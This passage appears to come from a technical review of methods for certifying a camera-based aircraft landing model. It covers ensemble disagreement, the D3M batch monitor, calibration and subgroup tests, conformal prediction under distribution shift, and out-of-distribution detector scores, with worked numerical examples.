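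The worst result was on estimating traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The researchers scored each method on its predictions and stated uncertainty together, and lower scores are better. The ensemble scored 2.39 and a single network 2.51. A baseline that predicts the same bell curve for every road scored 1.37, and a Gaussian process scored 0.98. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, including far from any sensor.

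Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights into one network. The averaged network generally performed worse than a single member, so the members had reached different weights that compute nearly the same function.

They explain this with a bound for tasks that predict a value at each point of a graph. If the members fit the training points exactly, their variance, summed over all points, is limited:

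total variance ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ measures how uneven the predictions are. It is the sum of squared differences between neighbours' predictions, averaged over members. E is the smallest unevenness that predictions can have while still fitting the training points. The constant λ is small when some points have only weak connections to any training point.

For example, take four points in a row, with training values of 0 and 3 at the ends. The smoothest fit is 0, 1, 2, 3, so E = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For this graph λ = 1. If the members' predictions have an average unevenness of 3.5, the variances at the two middle points add up to at most 0.5, whether the predictions there are right or wrong. Graph networks tend to produce smooth predictions because each layer mixes neighbouring points, and this limits how much the members can disagree. As with the linear models, the members share a strong bias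 that is unrelated to whether they are right.

### Training the members to disagree

If different random seeds don't produce enough variety among the models, a builder can reward variety directly during training. Earlier methods trained models to agree on normal data and disagree on a separate set of outliers. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) replaces the outliers with hard training images, meaning those on which the ensemble's loss is high.

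For each batch, their method picks two members at random and adds a penalty for agreeing. If p and q are the probabilities that they give to the class that one of them predicts, the penalty is

−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

If both members assign the class a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. If one assigns it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.2. The penalty counts more for harder images.

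To detect outliers, Rubinstein and colleagues compute a diversity score by taking the highest probability any member gives to each class and adding these up. They also divide by the number of classes, which doesn't change the ranking. If five members all answer (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the sum is 1. If one of them answers (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, it is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. If all five split 50/50 between the same two classes, the sum is 1 again. The score therefore responds only to disagreement, while the confidence of the averaged prediction also falls when the members share a doubt.

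The test used ImageNet photographs and ensembles of five models that shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in their last two layers. The table gives the AUROC for two sets of photographs with unfamiliar content and for ImageNet images with mild or severe corruption.

| Ensemble and score | OpenImages-O | iNaturalist | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, confidence | 0.909 | 0.958 | 0.615 | 0.833 |
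| Different seeds, diversity score | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Different training settings, confidence | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.642 | 0.861 |
| Different training settings, diversity score | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.643 | 0.849 |
| Trained to disagree, diversity score | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.681 | 0.894 |

When the models differed only in their seeds, their disagreement was far worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than one model's confidence. Varying the training settings as well removed most of this difference, which supports Valentin's advice to vary more than the seed. Training only one layer per member instead of two lowered the AUROC on OpenImages-O from 0.941 to 0.928. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that fitting a single linear layer leads every member towards the same solution, as with the linear models in the thesis.

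Better detection came with lower accuracy. The ensemble that best detected unfamiliar content classified 82.9% of normal images correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single model. The ensemble that best detected corruption classified only 1.0% correctly. Its five members predicted five different classes for almost every normal image, so it failed Criterion 4 and had no practical use. It achieved its AUROC because its diversity scores were slightly higher on corrupted images (4.16 and 4.46) than on normal ones (3.98).

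Even an accurate detector of mildly corrupted images may be unwanted, because the single model still classified 75.6% of those images correctly. The evaluation also reports the ensembles that did best on the outlier sets. Training used no outliers, but outliers were used to choose the ensembles, which Criterion 6 rules out.

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, chose their substitute for outliers before training the ensemble. They classify satellite images with spiking networks, which save energy by passing on brief pulses. Using several complete networks would cancel that saving, so they attach five small prediction heads to one frozen network. Heads trained on the same representation and labels can give nearly the same answers.

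They first ran five separately trained networks on altered copies of normal images to find images that would reveal differences. Disagreement was 0.023 on the originals and 0.288 under strong blur, while rotating an image by 90 degrees hardly affected the ensemble's confidence. They therefore blurred a random 30% of the training images and trained the heads to classify the clear images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. Three networks with five heads each matched or beat an ensemble of five complete networks on two of the outlier sets, with 38% fewer parameters.

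On a runway, this training could produce unnecessary flags. The model may still estimate the offset well from an image with slightly blurred sidelines, but the heads would have learned to disagree on it. This is a form of the conflict between sensitivity to outliers and accuracy on harmless shifts that Zhang and colleagues described (see Criterion 3).

### D3M: comparing a batch with normal batches

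A monitor can check whether disagreement has risen over a whole batch instead of judging each input. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed D3M, a method of this kind for classifiers in use. They require a monitor to work without labels for the new inputs and without the original training data, which may be private or too large to keep on the device. It should also give a warning after few inputs when the model's accuracy falls, and give none when the inputs change but the accuracy doesn't. This last requirement resembles Valentin's, since it concerns whether the output is still usable rather than whether the data look different.

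D3M works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The classifier gets a special last layer. For each class, this layer outputs a bell curve of possible scores instead of one score. The model's normal prediction is the most probable class after averaging over these curves.
2. **Calibrate.** The builder draws a batch of m normal inputs that the model did not train on. For each input, D3M samples scores from the curves, turns them into class probabilities and draws a class at random from these. It repeats this K times for the whole batch. For each repetition, it computes the share of inputs where the drawn class differs from the normal prediction, and it keeps the highest of the K shares. The builder does this for many batches, which gives a reference distribution of highest disagreement rates.
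3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same number for a batch of m new inputs and raises a warning if it reaches the top α of the reference distribution, for example the top 10%.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs and K is 3, and the drawn classes differ from the normal predictions on one, three and two inputs. The highest rate is 0.3. If 90% of the reference batches have a rate below 0.4, there is no warning at α = 10%. A new batch with a rate of 0.6 would cause one. If new inputs resemble the normal ones, the false-alarm rate is about α by construction. (A real K would be much larger than 3.)

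D3M retrains nothing and varies only the last layer, so its variation is even weaker than a change of seed. Nguyen and colleagues found that the sampled scores mostly agreed with the normal prediction, so they flatten the probabilities with a temperature setting and draw the class at random instead of taking the most probable one. Part of what D3M counts as disagreement is therefore the model's ordinary uncertainty between classes. An input with probabilities of 70% and 30% gets the less probable class in 30% of draws, even if the sampled scores don't vary.

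D3M was tested on three datasets in which the classifier's accuracy falls, with α set to 10%. The table compares how often D3M and Detectron gave a warning for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models while the system is in use.

| Source of the new inputs | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
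|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| A newly collected CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M came close to Detectron with much less computation, but it was less consistent. On the heart data, its detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. For batches of 20, its average detection rate was 25%, lower than for batches of 10.

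Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test whether D3M avoids false alarms when a model still performs well. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients of other ages into the test data, performance fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best alternatives.

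The mathematical guarantees cover an idealised version that searches for the model that disagrees most among all those that fit the normal data well. They assume that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For disagreement to imply a loss of accuracy, its rate must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the upper limit on how far the input distribution has moved and ε is the allowed error on normal data. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the rate must rise by at least 24 percentage points.

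Nguyen and colleagues also identify a limitation that no amount of data can remove. If well-fitting models can already disagree as much on normal inputs as on the new ones, the idealised method detects harmful shifts hardly more often than it raises false alarms. Training a more accurate classifier makes this less likely, because fewer alternative models then fit the normal data equally well.

Disagreement between retrained models doesn't help when the correct answers change but the inputs look the same. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated changes in about 590,000 card transactions, for which the true labels arrive only after weeks or months. Label-free monitoring detected every simulated shift in the inputs, but never detected a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the input distribution stayed the same. The equivalent on an aircraft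 would be a camera that slips 2 degrees in its mount. A yaw of 3 degrees would then look like a yaw of 5, the images would still be ordinary, and all the models would agree on the wrong value.

The test also gives one verdict for a whole batch, while the flight controls need a decision about each image. One picture of a cat among 50 runway images changes the disagreement rate by at most 2 percentage points, so the batch would probably pass and the system would use the estimate from the cat picture. Collecting 50 images at one per second also takes 50 seconds of a three-minute approach. The images from one approach all show the same runway at about the same time of day, whereas the reference batches mix images from many flights, so a batch from an ordinary approach could look unusual.

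Batches are better for detecting a small loss of accuracy that no single image would show. An operator could collect the images from a month of landings, check whether disagreement among the retrained models has risen since certification, and decide whether the model needs new training data. Deciding whether to rely on the model for each image would still require a detector that works on single inputs.

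## Criterion 5: is the stated uncertainty right?

Models that agree on an aircraft's offset can still give the wrong uncertainty for it. A flight controller needs the uncertainty as well as the offset, because it can act on "2 metres left, give or take half a metre" in ways that it can't act on "2 metres left, give or take 8 metres". Criterion 5 requires the stated uncertainty to be right for every accepted input.

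### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

The model that Valentin proposes gives a bell curve for each output. For any probability p, the curve yields an interval that should contain the true value with that probability:

T_p(x) = [F⁻¹(0.5 − p/2), F⁻¹(0.5 + p/2)]

Here F⁻¹(q) is the value with a share q of the predicted probability below it. If the model predicts an offset of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, its 68% interval runs from 1 to 3 metres and its 90% interval from 0.36 to 3.64 metres.

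The predictions are calibrated if the interval's coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true value, matches p at every level:

P(y ∈ T_p(x)) ≈ p for all p between 0 and 1

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictions are, which for bell curves is measured by their standard deviation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) shows why calibration isn't enough with a weather forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated if that chance equals the yearly average, but it doesn't change with the season or the weather.

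For safety-critical systems, Valentin replaces the "≈" with "≥", so a 90% interval must contain the true value at least 90% of the time. An interval that is too wide may include unsafe positions when the aircraft is safe, and at worst the aircraft abandons a landing it could have made safely. An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous because it may contain only safe positions when the aircraft is in danger. But a model that always outputs "somewhere between 10 metres left and 10 metres right" meets the one-sided condition, and the thesis's tests put no upper limit on width, so a builder has to set one separately.

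### Two tests

For the first test, the tester draws the calibration curve by measuring, for each level p, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The model fails if this share is below 0.9 × p at any level. The table shows how a model would do if its errors followed a bell curve but were 20% larger than stated.

| Stated level | Share of true values inside | Lowest share that passes |
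|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 45% |
| 70% | 61% | 63% |
| 90% | 83% | 81% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |

The model fails at 50% and 70% but passes at the levels that matter most for a landing. The tolerance is a proportion of the stated level, so it is very loose for the widest intervals. A 99% interval should miss one time in a hundred, but the test allows almost eleven misses. A safer test would limit the misses instead, for example to one and a half times the expected number.

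The example is realistic. In the 2025 runway study, Valentin and colleagues called their model slightly overconfident and suggested widening its standard deviations by about 20%.

The other test checks the spread of the predictions against the spread of the true values. For each image, the tester computes u = F(y), the share of the predicted probability that lies below the true value. If the model predicts 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 and the true offset is 3 metres, u is 0.84. For a calibrated model, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If a model is overconfident, true values often fall far out in the tails of its predictions, which pushes u towards 0 or 1 and raises the variance. An overcautious model has a lower variance, which the safety version allows. With the 10% tolerance, a model fails if the variance is above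 about 0.092. The model in the table has a variance of 0.100 and fails.

Each test catches errors that the other misses. If a model always places the aircraft exactly one standard deviation too far left, every u is 0.84. The variance of u is then zero, so the model passes the spread test, but its calibration curve is at zero for every level below 68%.

Getting the overall size of the errors right doesn't guarantee the right coverage either. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) add uncertainty estimates to models that locate points in an image, such as a person's knees or the corners of a runway. On photographs of people, they rescaled the predicted bell curves to fit the real errors better. For one large model, this brought the stated variances closer to the observed ones, but the average gap between stated and observed coverage grew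 from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points, because too many of the errors were very large for a bell curve to describe. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the gap fell to 0.2 points.

### Why the average is not enough

A model can pass both tests even if its predictions don't depend on the input. Valentin's example has five possible inputs, numbered 1 to 5, with the middle ones the most common. The true value for input x follows a bell curve with mean x − 3 and variance 1. The model predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2 for every input, so its 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. The thesis doesn't give exact frequencies for the inputs, but the example works with those in the table.

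| Input | Frequency | Mean true value | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | −2 | 63% |
| 2 | 4/16 | −1 | 91% |
| 3 | 6/16 | 0 | 98% |
| 4 | 4/16 | 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 2 | 63% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 90% |

Overall coverage exactly matches the stated level, because excess coverage on the common inputs offsets the shortfall on the rare ones. If inputs 1 and 5 were dawn and dusk, more than a third of the intervals at those hours would miss the true value.

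Valentin's thesis requires calibration for features that mean something to people, and gives the example of a model that is too cautious by day and overconfident at dusk and dawn. It doesn't require calibration for every feature that affects the true value, because no model can adjust its uncertainty to something the input doesn't show.

### The subgroup test

To test this, an evaluator sorts the labelled images by one feature, such as the hour, and cuts the sorted list into groups of at least N images. They run both tests on every group, then repeat this for each of the other labelled features, including both content and style.

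The groups must be large, because a perfectly calibrated model can fail on a small group by chance. Valentin estimated how often this happens by simulation, drawing true values from the distribution that the model predicts, so that every failure is a false rejection. With the 10% tolerance, the calibration-curve test wrongly rejected 64% of groups of 100, 31% of groups of 1,000 and 2% of groups of 10,000. The thesis recommends groups of 10,000 and gives their false rejection rate as below 1% in the main text and about 1% in the appendix. The simulation had only 100 trials for each size, too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

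Some tests will still fail by chance, so the last step is to check whether there are too many failures for chance to explain. If each of n tests has a false rejection rate of 1%, the number of false rejections follows a binomial distribution, and Valentin suggests a cut-off probability of 0.1%. For example, five features with five groups each and two tests per group make 50 tests. A perfectly calibrated model then has a 0.16% chance of four or more failures and a 0.015% chance of five or more, so the model is rejected if at least five tests fail. If the false rejection rate were 2%, the chance of five or more failures would be 0.32%, and the model would be rejected only if at least six tests failed.

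This count assumes that the tests are independent, but they all use the same images, sorted by different features, so one batch of bad images can cause several failures. It also treats every failure as possibly due to chance, so a model that is overconfident only at dusk might fail both dusk tests, pass the other 48, and be certified. Repeating each failed test on fresh images would help, since a calibrated model would fail the same test twice only about once in 10,000 times.

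### How many images this takes

Five groups of 10,000 make 50,000 labelled images, none of them used in training. The tester can reuse the same images for every feature by sorting them again. Testing two features together, such as every combination of hour and offset, takes 25 groups and 250,000 images.

The 2025 runway study had 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images. The whole dataset would barely fill one group, and the validation images alone would fill a group of 1,000, for which the false rejection rate is 31%. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) used 11,546 training and 2,886 validation images from the same collection, all synthetic.

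Most of this demand comes from testing narrow intervals that nobody would use in a cockpit. At a stated level of 5%, a group of 1,000 images should have 50 true values inside the interval, and chance moves that number by about 7 either way. The tolerance is only 5, so even a perfectly calibrated model often fails. At a level of 50%, the expected number is 500, chance moves it by about 16, and the tolerance is 50. A tester who checks only levels of 50% and above could therefore use groups of 1,000 and keep the false rejection rate below 1%. The spread test needs only a little over 400 images per group. Five groups of 1,000 would take 5,000 images, which is four times the size of the runway study's validation set but feasible to collect.

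### From familiar to unfamiliar inputs

All these tests use images like those in the training data. Valentin infers calibration on unfamiliar images from the first four criteria instead of measuring it.

This inference can fail because criteria 1 to 4 concern the features that the estimate needs, and the size of the error can also depend on other features. Haze, for example, doesn't change an aircraft's offset but makes it harder to read. An encoder might recover the offset reasonably well in haze, and retrained models might agree, but the stated spread might still be the one for a clear day. Criteria 1 to 4 wouldn't reveal this because none of them tests the spread.

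Later work on landing systems is more cautious than the thesis. Valentin and colleagues (2025) expect calibrated uncertainty only on data to which the model generalises well, and say that elsewhere it may be highly confident and badly wrong. Klushyn and colleagues found good calibration on ordinary landing images, but on a foggy approach to Charlotte airport their model failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently reveal these failures. They explain that the model learned its uncertainty from errors on training images, so it can't account for kinds of input absent from those images.

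Valentin's inference applies only to images that pass the first four criteria, so the foggy frames don't refute it. If the fog hid the runway corners, Criterion 1 should have flagged those frames. To test the inference directly, someone would have to collect labelled images from new conditions, keep those that pass Criteria 1 to 4, and measure the coverage on them.

Simply widening all the intervals is a poor remedy. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that a classifier can be calibrated on average while it is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones. A single correction factor makes one of these problems worse. They use an ensemble and two factors: one rescales each member's own uncertainty, and the other, c₂, stretches the differences between members. For two classes, a member's output f is the log-odds of the first class, and with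 the first factor left at 1 the adjustment is

f′ₘ = f̄ + c₂ × (fₘ − f̄)

where f̄ is the members' average. On a familiar input, two members might give log-odds of 1.9 and 2.1. With c₂ = 3 these become 1.7 and 2.3, and the averaged probability hardly moves, from 88.0% to 87.7%. On an unfamiliar input, the members might give 1 and 3. These become −1 and 5, and the probability drops from 84% to 63%.

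On text classification, this reduced the size of the prediction sets by up to 20% compared with earlier calibration methods, and five members with two factors could do better than as many as 50 with one. The method still depends on the members disagreeing more on unfamiliar inputs, which they don't always do (see Criterion 4). The builder chooses both factors using normal data, so nothing checks that c₂ is large enough for inputs stranger than any in that data.

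### What calibration can mean for a single input

Under Valentin's definition, calibration for a single image comes down to how many of the retrained models give an interval that contains the true value. Another way to give "90%" a meaning is to think of all the situations that would produce the same image. A camera has limited resolution, so slightly different offsets can give identical pixels, and the true values behind one image form a small distribution. Conditional coverage is the requirement that the interval C contain the true value with probability 1 − α for every possible input x:

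P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

Average coverage is a much weaker guarantee than coverage for each kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients to keep the average at 95%.

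No method can guarantee conditional coverage from data alone. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees it for all possible distributions must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The same image almost never occurs twice, so the data contain no other example of it to learn from. Without some assumption, the true value could behave quite differently at that exact image, and only an unlimited interval protects against that.

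We can judge the stated uncertainty without labelled outliers if we assume that similar inputs have similar errors. Valentin's inference from criteria 1 to 4 relies on this kind of assumption, with similarity measured in semantic features.

Barber and colleagues also examined a compromise that guarantees 95% coverage for every possible subgroup making up at least 10% of the population. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this. At most 0.5% of all cases then miss, and even if all the misses fall in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there is 5%. For errors that follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. Protecting every subgroup of at least 1% in the same way would take 99.95% intervals.

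These results concern every conceivable subgroup. The problem is easier if someone names the relevant subgroups beforehand, for example only groups of similar patients. Valentin's subgroup test does this with its list of labelled features, so, like the disentanglement test under Criterion 2, it covers only those features.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage without assuming anything about the model or the shape of its errors. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, corrects the intervals instead of testing them:

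1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n images with known true values.
2. Compute the model's absolute error on each image that was set aside.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new image, give the interval from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

With 19 images and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 metres, every new estimate gets an interval of 1.4 metres either way. If the new image is the same kind of image as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the probability that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its intervals are wider. Higher targets need more images because k must not exceed the number of images. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999, and with fewer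 the method returns an unlimited interval.

In this form, every image gets an interval of the same width. Dividing each error by the model's stated spread before sorting makes the intervals wider where that spread is larger. Criterion 6 covers how to set a detector's threshold with the same counting argument.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new image with one of the images set aside wouldn't change the probabilities. Exchangeability fails if the builder collected the images by day and the new one was taken at dusk, because dusk errors may be larger. Valentin notes that the proof of coverage doesn't hold for samples from another distribution, so the detector is still needed alongside conformal prediction.

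### Correcting for a known shift

If someone knows how the inputs have shifted, they can reweight the errors. The method, which Tibshirani and others described in 2019, gives each image a weight w(x), which is how common such images are in use divided by how common they were in the calibration data.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration images are from daytime and 20 from dusk, and errors exceed 2 metres in two of the daytime images and six of the dusk images. An interval of ±2 metres then contains 92% of the true values, enough for a 90% target. If half the images in use are from dusk, each dusk calibration image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each daytime one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted share of errors above 2 metres is (2 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/100, or about 16%, so the interval has to be wider to meet the target.

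The method also gives the new image a weight and treats its error as unlimited. If such images were very rare in the calibration data, this weight is large enough to make the interval unlimited too, which is a reasonable answer and equivalent to flagging the image. However, the method needs the ratio w(x), which must be known or estimated from a collection of new inputs, and a single strange image is not enough to estimate it. The correction also assumes covariate shift, where the relation between image and true value stays the same. Other weights exist for label shift, where only the frequency of the answers changes.

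Even when the shift is unknown, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of error scores in calibration and in use, according to a result summarised in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.05, a 90% interval still has at least 85% coverage. But computing the distance requires the true values of the new inputs, which the operator doesn't have.

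### How far coverage falls in practice

A shift can be harmless. In a small simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), errors grew with x, and the calibration inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the new inputs were mostly small, the coverage of 90% intervals rose to 94.6%. The intervals were about 18% wider than necessary, which the one-sided rule allows.

Other cases are much worse. *KMM-CP* (2026) applied ordinary conformal prediction to molecular datasets, first with a random split, then with a shift in molecular structure. The table gives the gap between target and actual coverage, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

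| Dataset | Random split | Shifted split |
|---|---|---|
| AMES | 1.2 points | 8.4 points |
| HIV | 0.4 points | 18.3 points |
| BBB-Martins | 3.5 points | 45.8 points |

For classifiers, researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, use groups of equal size, because with fixed confidence ranges a model can score well by having all its confidences in one group. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for uncorrected classifiers when the inputs change from ImageNet photographs to sketches. Its proposed correction often brought the error below 15%, which is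 still large for a system that acts on the stated probabilities.

Lee's experiment suggests that the size of a distribution shift is a poor predictor of how much coverage a model loses. Lee trained models for eight classification tasks from one supply-chain dataset, such as predicting payment terms. The training data came from before February 2020, the calibration data from the following months and the test data from after July 2020, with a coverage target of 90%. All eight tasks went through the same disruption from COVID-19, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Three standard measures of distribution shift registered a change in all eight tasks, and none had a correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage. An alarm based only on the inputs would have gone off for all eight models, including the one that lost almost no coverage.

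The loss correlated more closely with how heavily a model relied on one feature (0.83 across the eight tasks). In the worst case, a single feature accounted for 54% of the total feature importance. Another model, whose top feature accounted for 43%, lost almost nothing because its second most important feature stayed stable. The measure worked for models built from successive decision trees but much less well for neural networks, where the correlation was 0.43, so it wouldn't transfer to a runway camera. The result still supports Valentin's decision to define an out-of-distribution input by the model's behaviour rather than by the input's distance from the data.

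Unlabelled new data can restore some of the lost coverage. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates a classifier with its own predictions on the new inputs in place of true labels, and partly randomises the predicted labels where the classifier is unsure. On images of digits and everyday objects, this reduced the loss of coverage, but the prediction sets grew. The method also needs a batch of new inputs before it can start.

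### Coverage on the accepted inputs

A landing system uses only the intervals for images that its detector accepts, so only those need to be right. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) computes coverage on answered inputs only for methods that may decline to answer, and always reports it with the share of inputs declined and the number answered. Without those two numbers, the coverage can mislead. Suppose one detector accepts 900 of 1,000 dusk images, with 88% coverage, and another accepts 30, with 97%. The second figure reflects one miss in 30 images, too few to estimate the detector's true coverage well, and that system would be unavailable for almost every dusk landing. The benchmark also reports the lowest coverage among a fixed set of groups, as a practical substitute for coverage at every input.

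The detector can disturb the calibration, because it changes which inputs remain. In the photographs of people, Klushyn and colleagues discarded the points with the largest stated uncertainty, about 17% of the total. For their smaller model with the heavy-tailed distribution, this raised the average coverage error from 0.16 to 0.49 percentage points. That increase is small, but a detector that flags more inputs, or flags them for reasons related to the size of the error, could cause a larger one. The builder should therefore finalize the detector before running the calibration and subgroup tests, and run those tests only on the images it accepts.

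## Criterion 6: building a detector from normal data alone

Criterion 6 forbids outlier labels because a detector built with them may fit those outliers and miss others. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, trained networks to separate a normal dataset, such as small photographs, from one outlier dataset, such as handwritten digits. The networks were almost always right about images from those two datasets. When the outliers came from a third dataset, average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, a runway detector trained on 500 pictures of fog and 500 of snow may detect fog and snow well but accept images taken through a smeared lens.

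Shafaei and colleagues recommend using the most varied outlier set available, with a method that has little freedom to fit it. Valentin's rule is stricter, which makes sense for a certified system because nobody can show that a collection of outliers is varied enough.

### Three kinds of data a detector may do without

People describe detectors as built "without labels" or "without outliers", and these phrases can mean different things.

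- **Outlier labels** mark an input as out-of-distribution. Criterion 6 forbids only these.
- **Class labels** give the known category of a normal input, such as cat or dog. A detector can depend on them and still meet Criterion 6.
- **Outliers of any kind** include unmarked ones. A builder can use data that contains outliers without knowing which inputs they are.

The last case arises when someone collects inputs from a system already in use. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, calls this "wild" data and models it as a mixture:

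P_wild = (1 − π) × P_in + π × P_out

Here P_in is the distribution of normal inputs, P_out is the distribution of outliers, and π is the unknown share of outliers. If π is 0.01, 10,000 images from ordinary flights contain about 100 unlabelled outliers. A method that learns from this mixture satisfies Valentin's wording, even though it learns from outliers.

Made-up outliers are the opposite case. The builder uses no real outliers, but knows which examples are made up and trains the model to treat them as outliers.

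### Choosing a score

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The "confidence" of earlier sections is the maximum softmax probability. For logits z₁ to z_K it is

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy score uses only the denominator:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Normal inputs should have a high maximum probability and a low energy. (Some papers, including Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave out the minus sign, which reverses the direction.)

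Suppose an image's logits for cat, dog and truck are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The maximum probability is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84, and the energy is −log 23.8, or −3.17. Another image with logits 0, −2 and −3 has the same maximum probability, because the gaps between the logits are the same, but its energy is −0.17. The maximum probability measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, while the energy also reflects how strongly the image supports any class.

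The runway model estimates numbers and has no logits, so it needs a score based on its representation f(x). The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the representation lies from the nearest class centre, relative to how widely the training data spread in that direction:

M(x) = minᵢ (f(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average representation of class i, and the covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of the representations. Strictly, M is the squared distance. For example, if one number in the representation has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 5, an input that is 3 units off in the first number scores 9, while one that is 3 units off in the second scores 9/25, or 0.36. A model without classes can use a single centre for all its training data.

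The nearest-neighbour distance compares the input with individual training examples:

D_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the training input whose representation is the k-th closest to that of x. This score assumes nothing about the shape of the training data. If the representations of a class form a ring, the Mahalanobis distance is smallest in the empty middle, so an outlier there looks normal, while the nearest-neighbour distance is large there. With k above 1, a single bad training image can't make a similar outlier look normal. However, the system has to store the training representations and search them for every new input.

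A builder can also use the disagreement between retrained models as the score (see Criterion 4).

### Setting the threshold

The builder computes the score for normal inputs that were not used in training, then sets the threshold to accept a chosen share of them, often 95%. Training inputs are unsuitable because the model has already adapted to them. With the nearest-neighbour score and k = 1, each training input would be its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero.

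A conformal p-value does the same job with an exact guarantee. If the builder has the scores of n normal inputs, the p-value of a new input is

p(x) = (1 + number of the n inputs that score at least as unusual as x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α. For example, if 12 of 999 normal images look at least as unusual as the new one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The detector flags the image at α = 5% but accepts it at α = 1%.

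If the new image is normal and exchangeable with the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, by the counting argument for conformal prediction under Criterion 5. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with 19 normal images can never flag anything at an α below 5%. A p-value of 0.013 means that about 1.3% of normal images look at least this unusual, not that the image has a 1.3% chance of being normal.

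The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of normal images. With 1,000 images and α = 5%, the false-alarm rate of any one detector will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. Five checks that each flag 1% of normal images can together flag up to 5%, so the builder has to divide the acceptable rate among the checks.

### How many flags are real

A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs flags the other 5%, so when outliers are rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose a million inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which is about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged input in 626 is an outlier.

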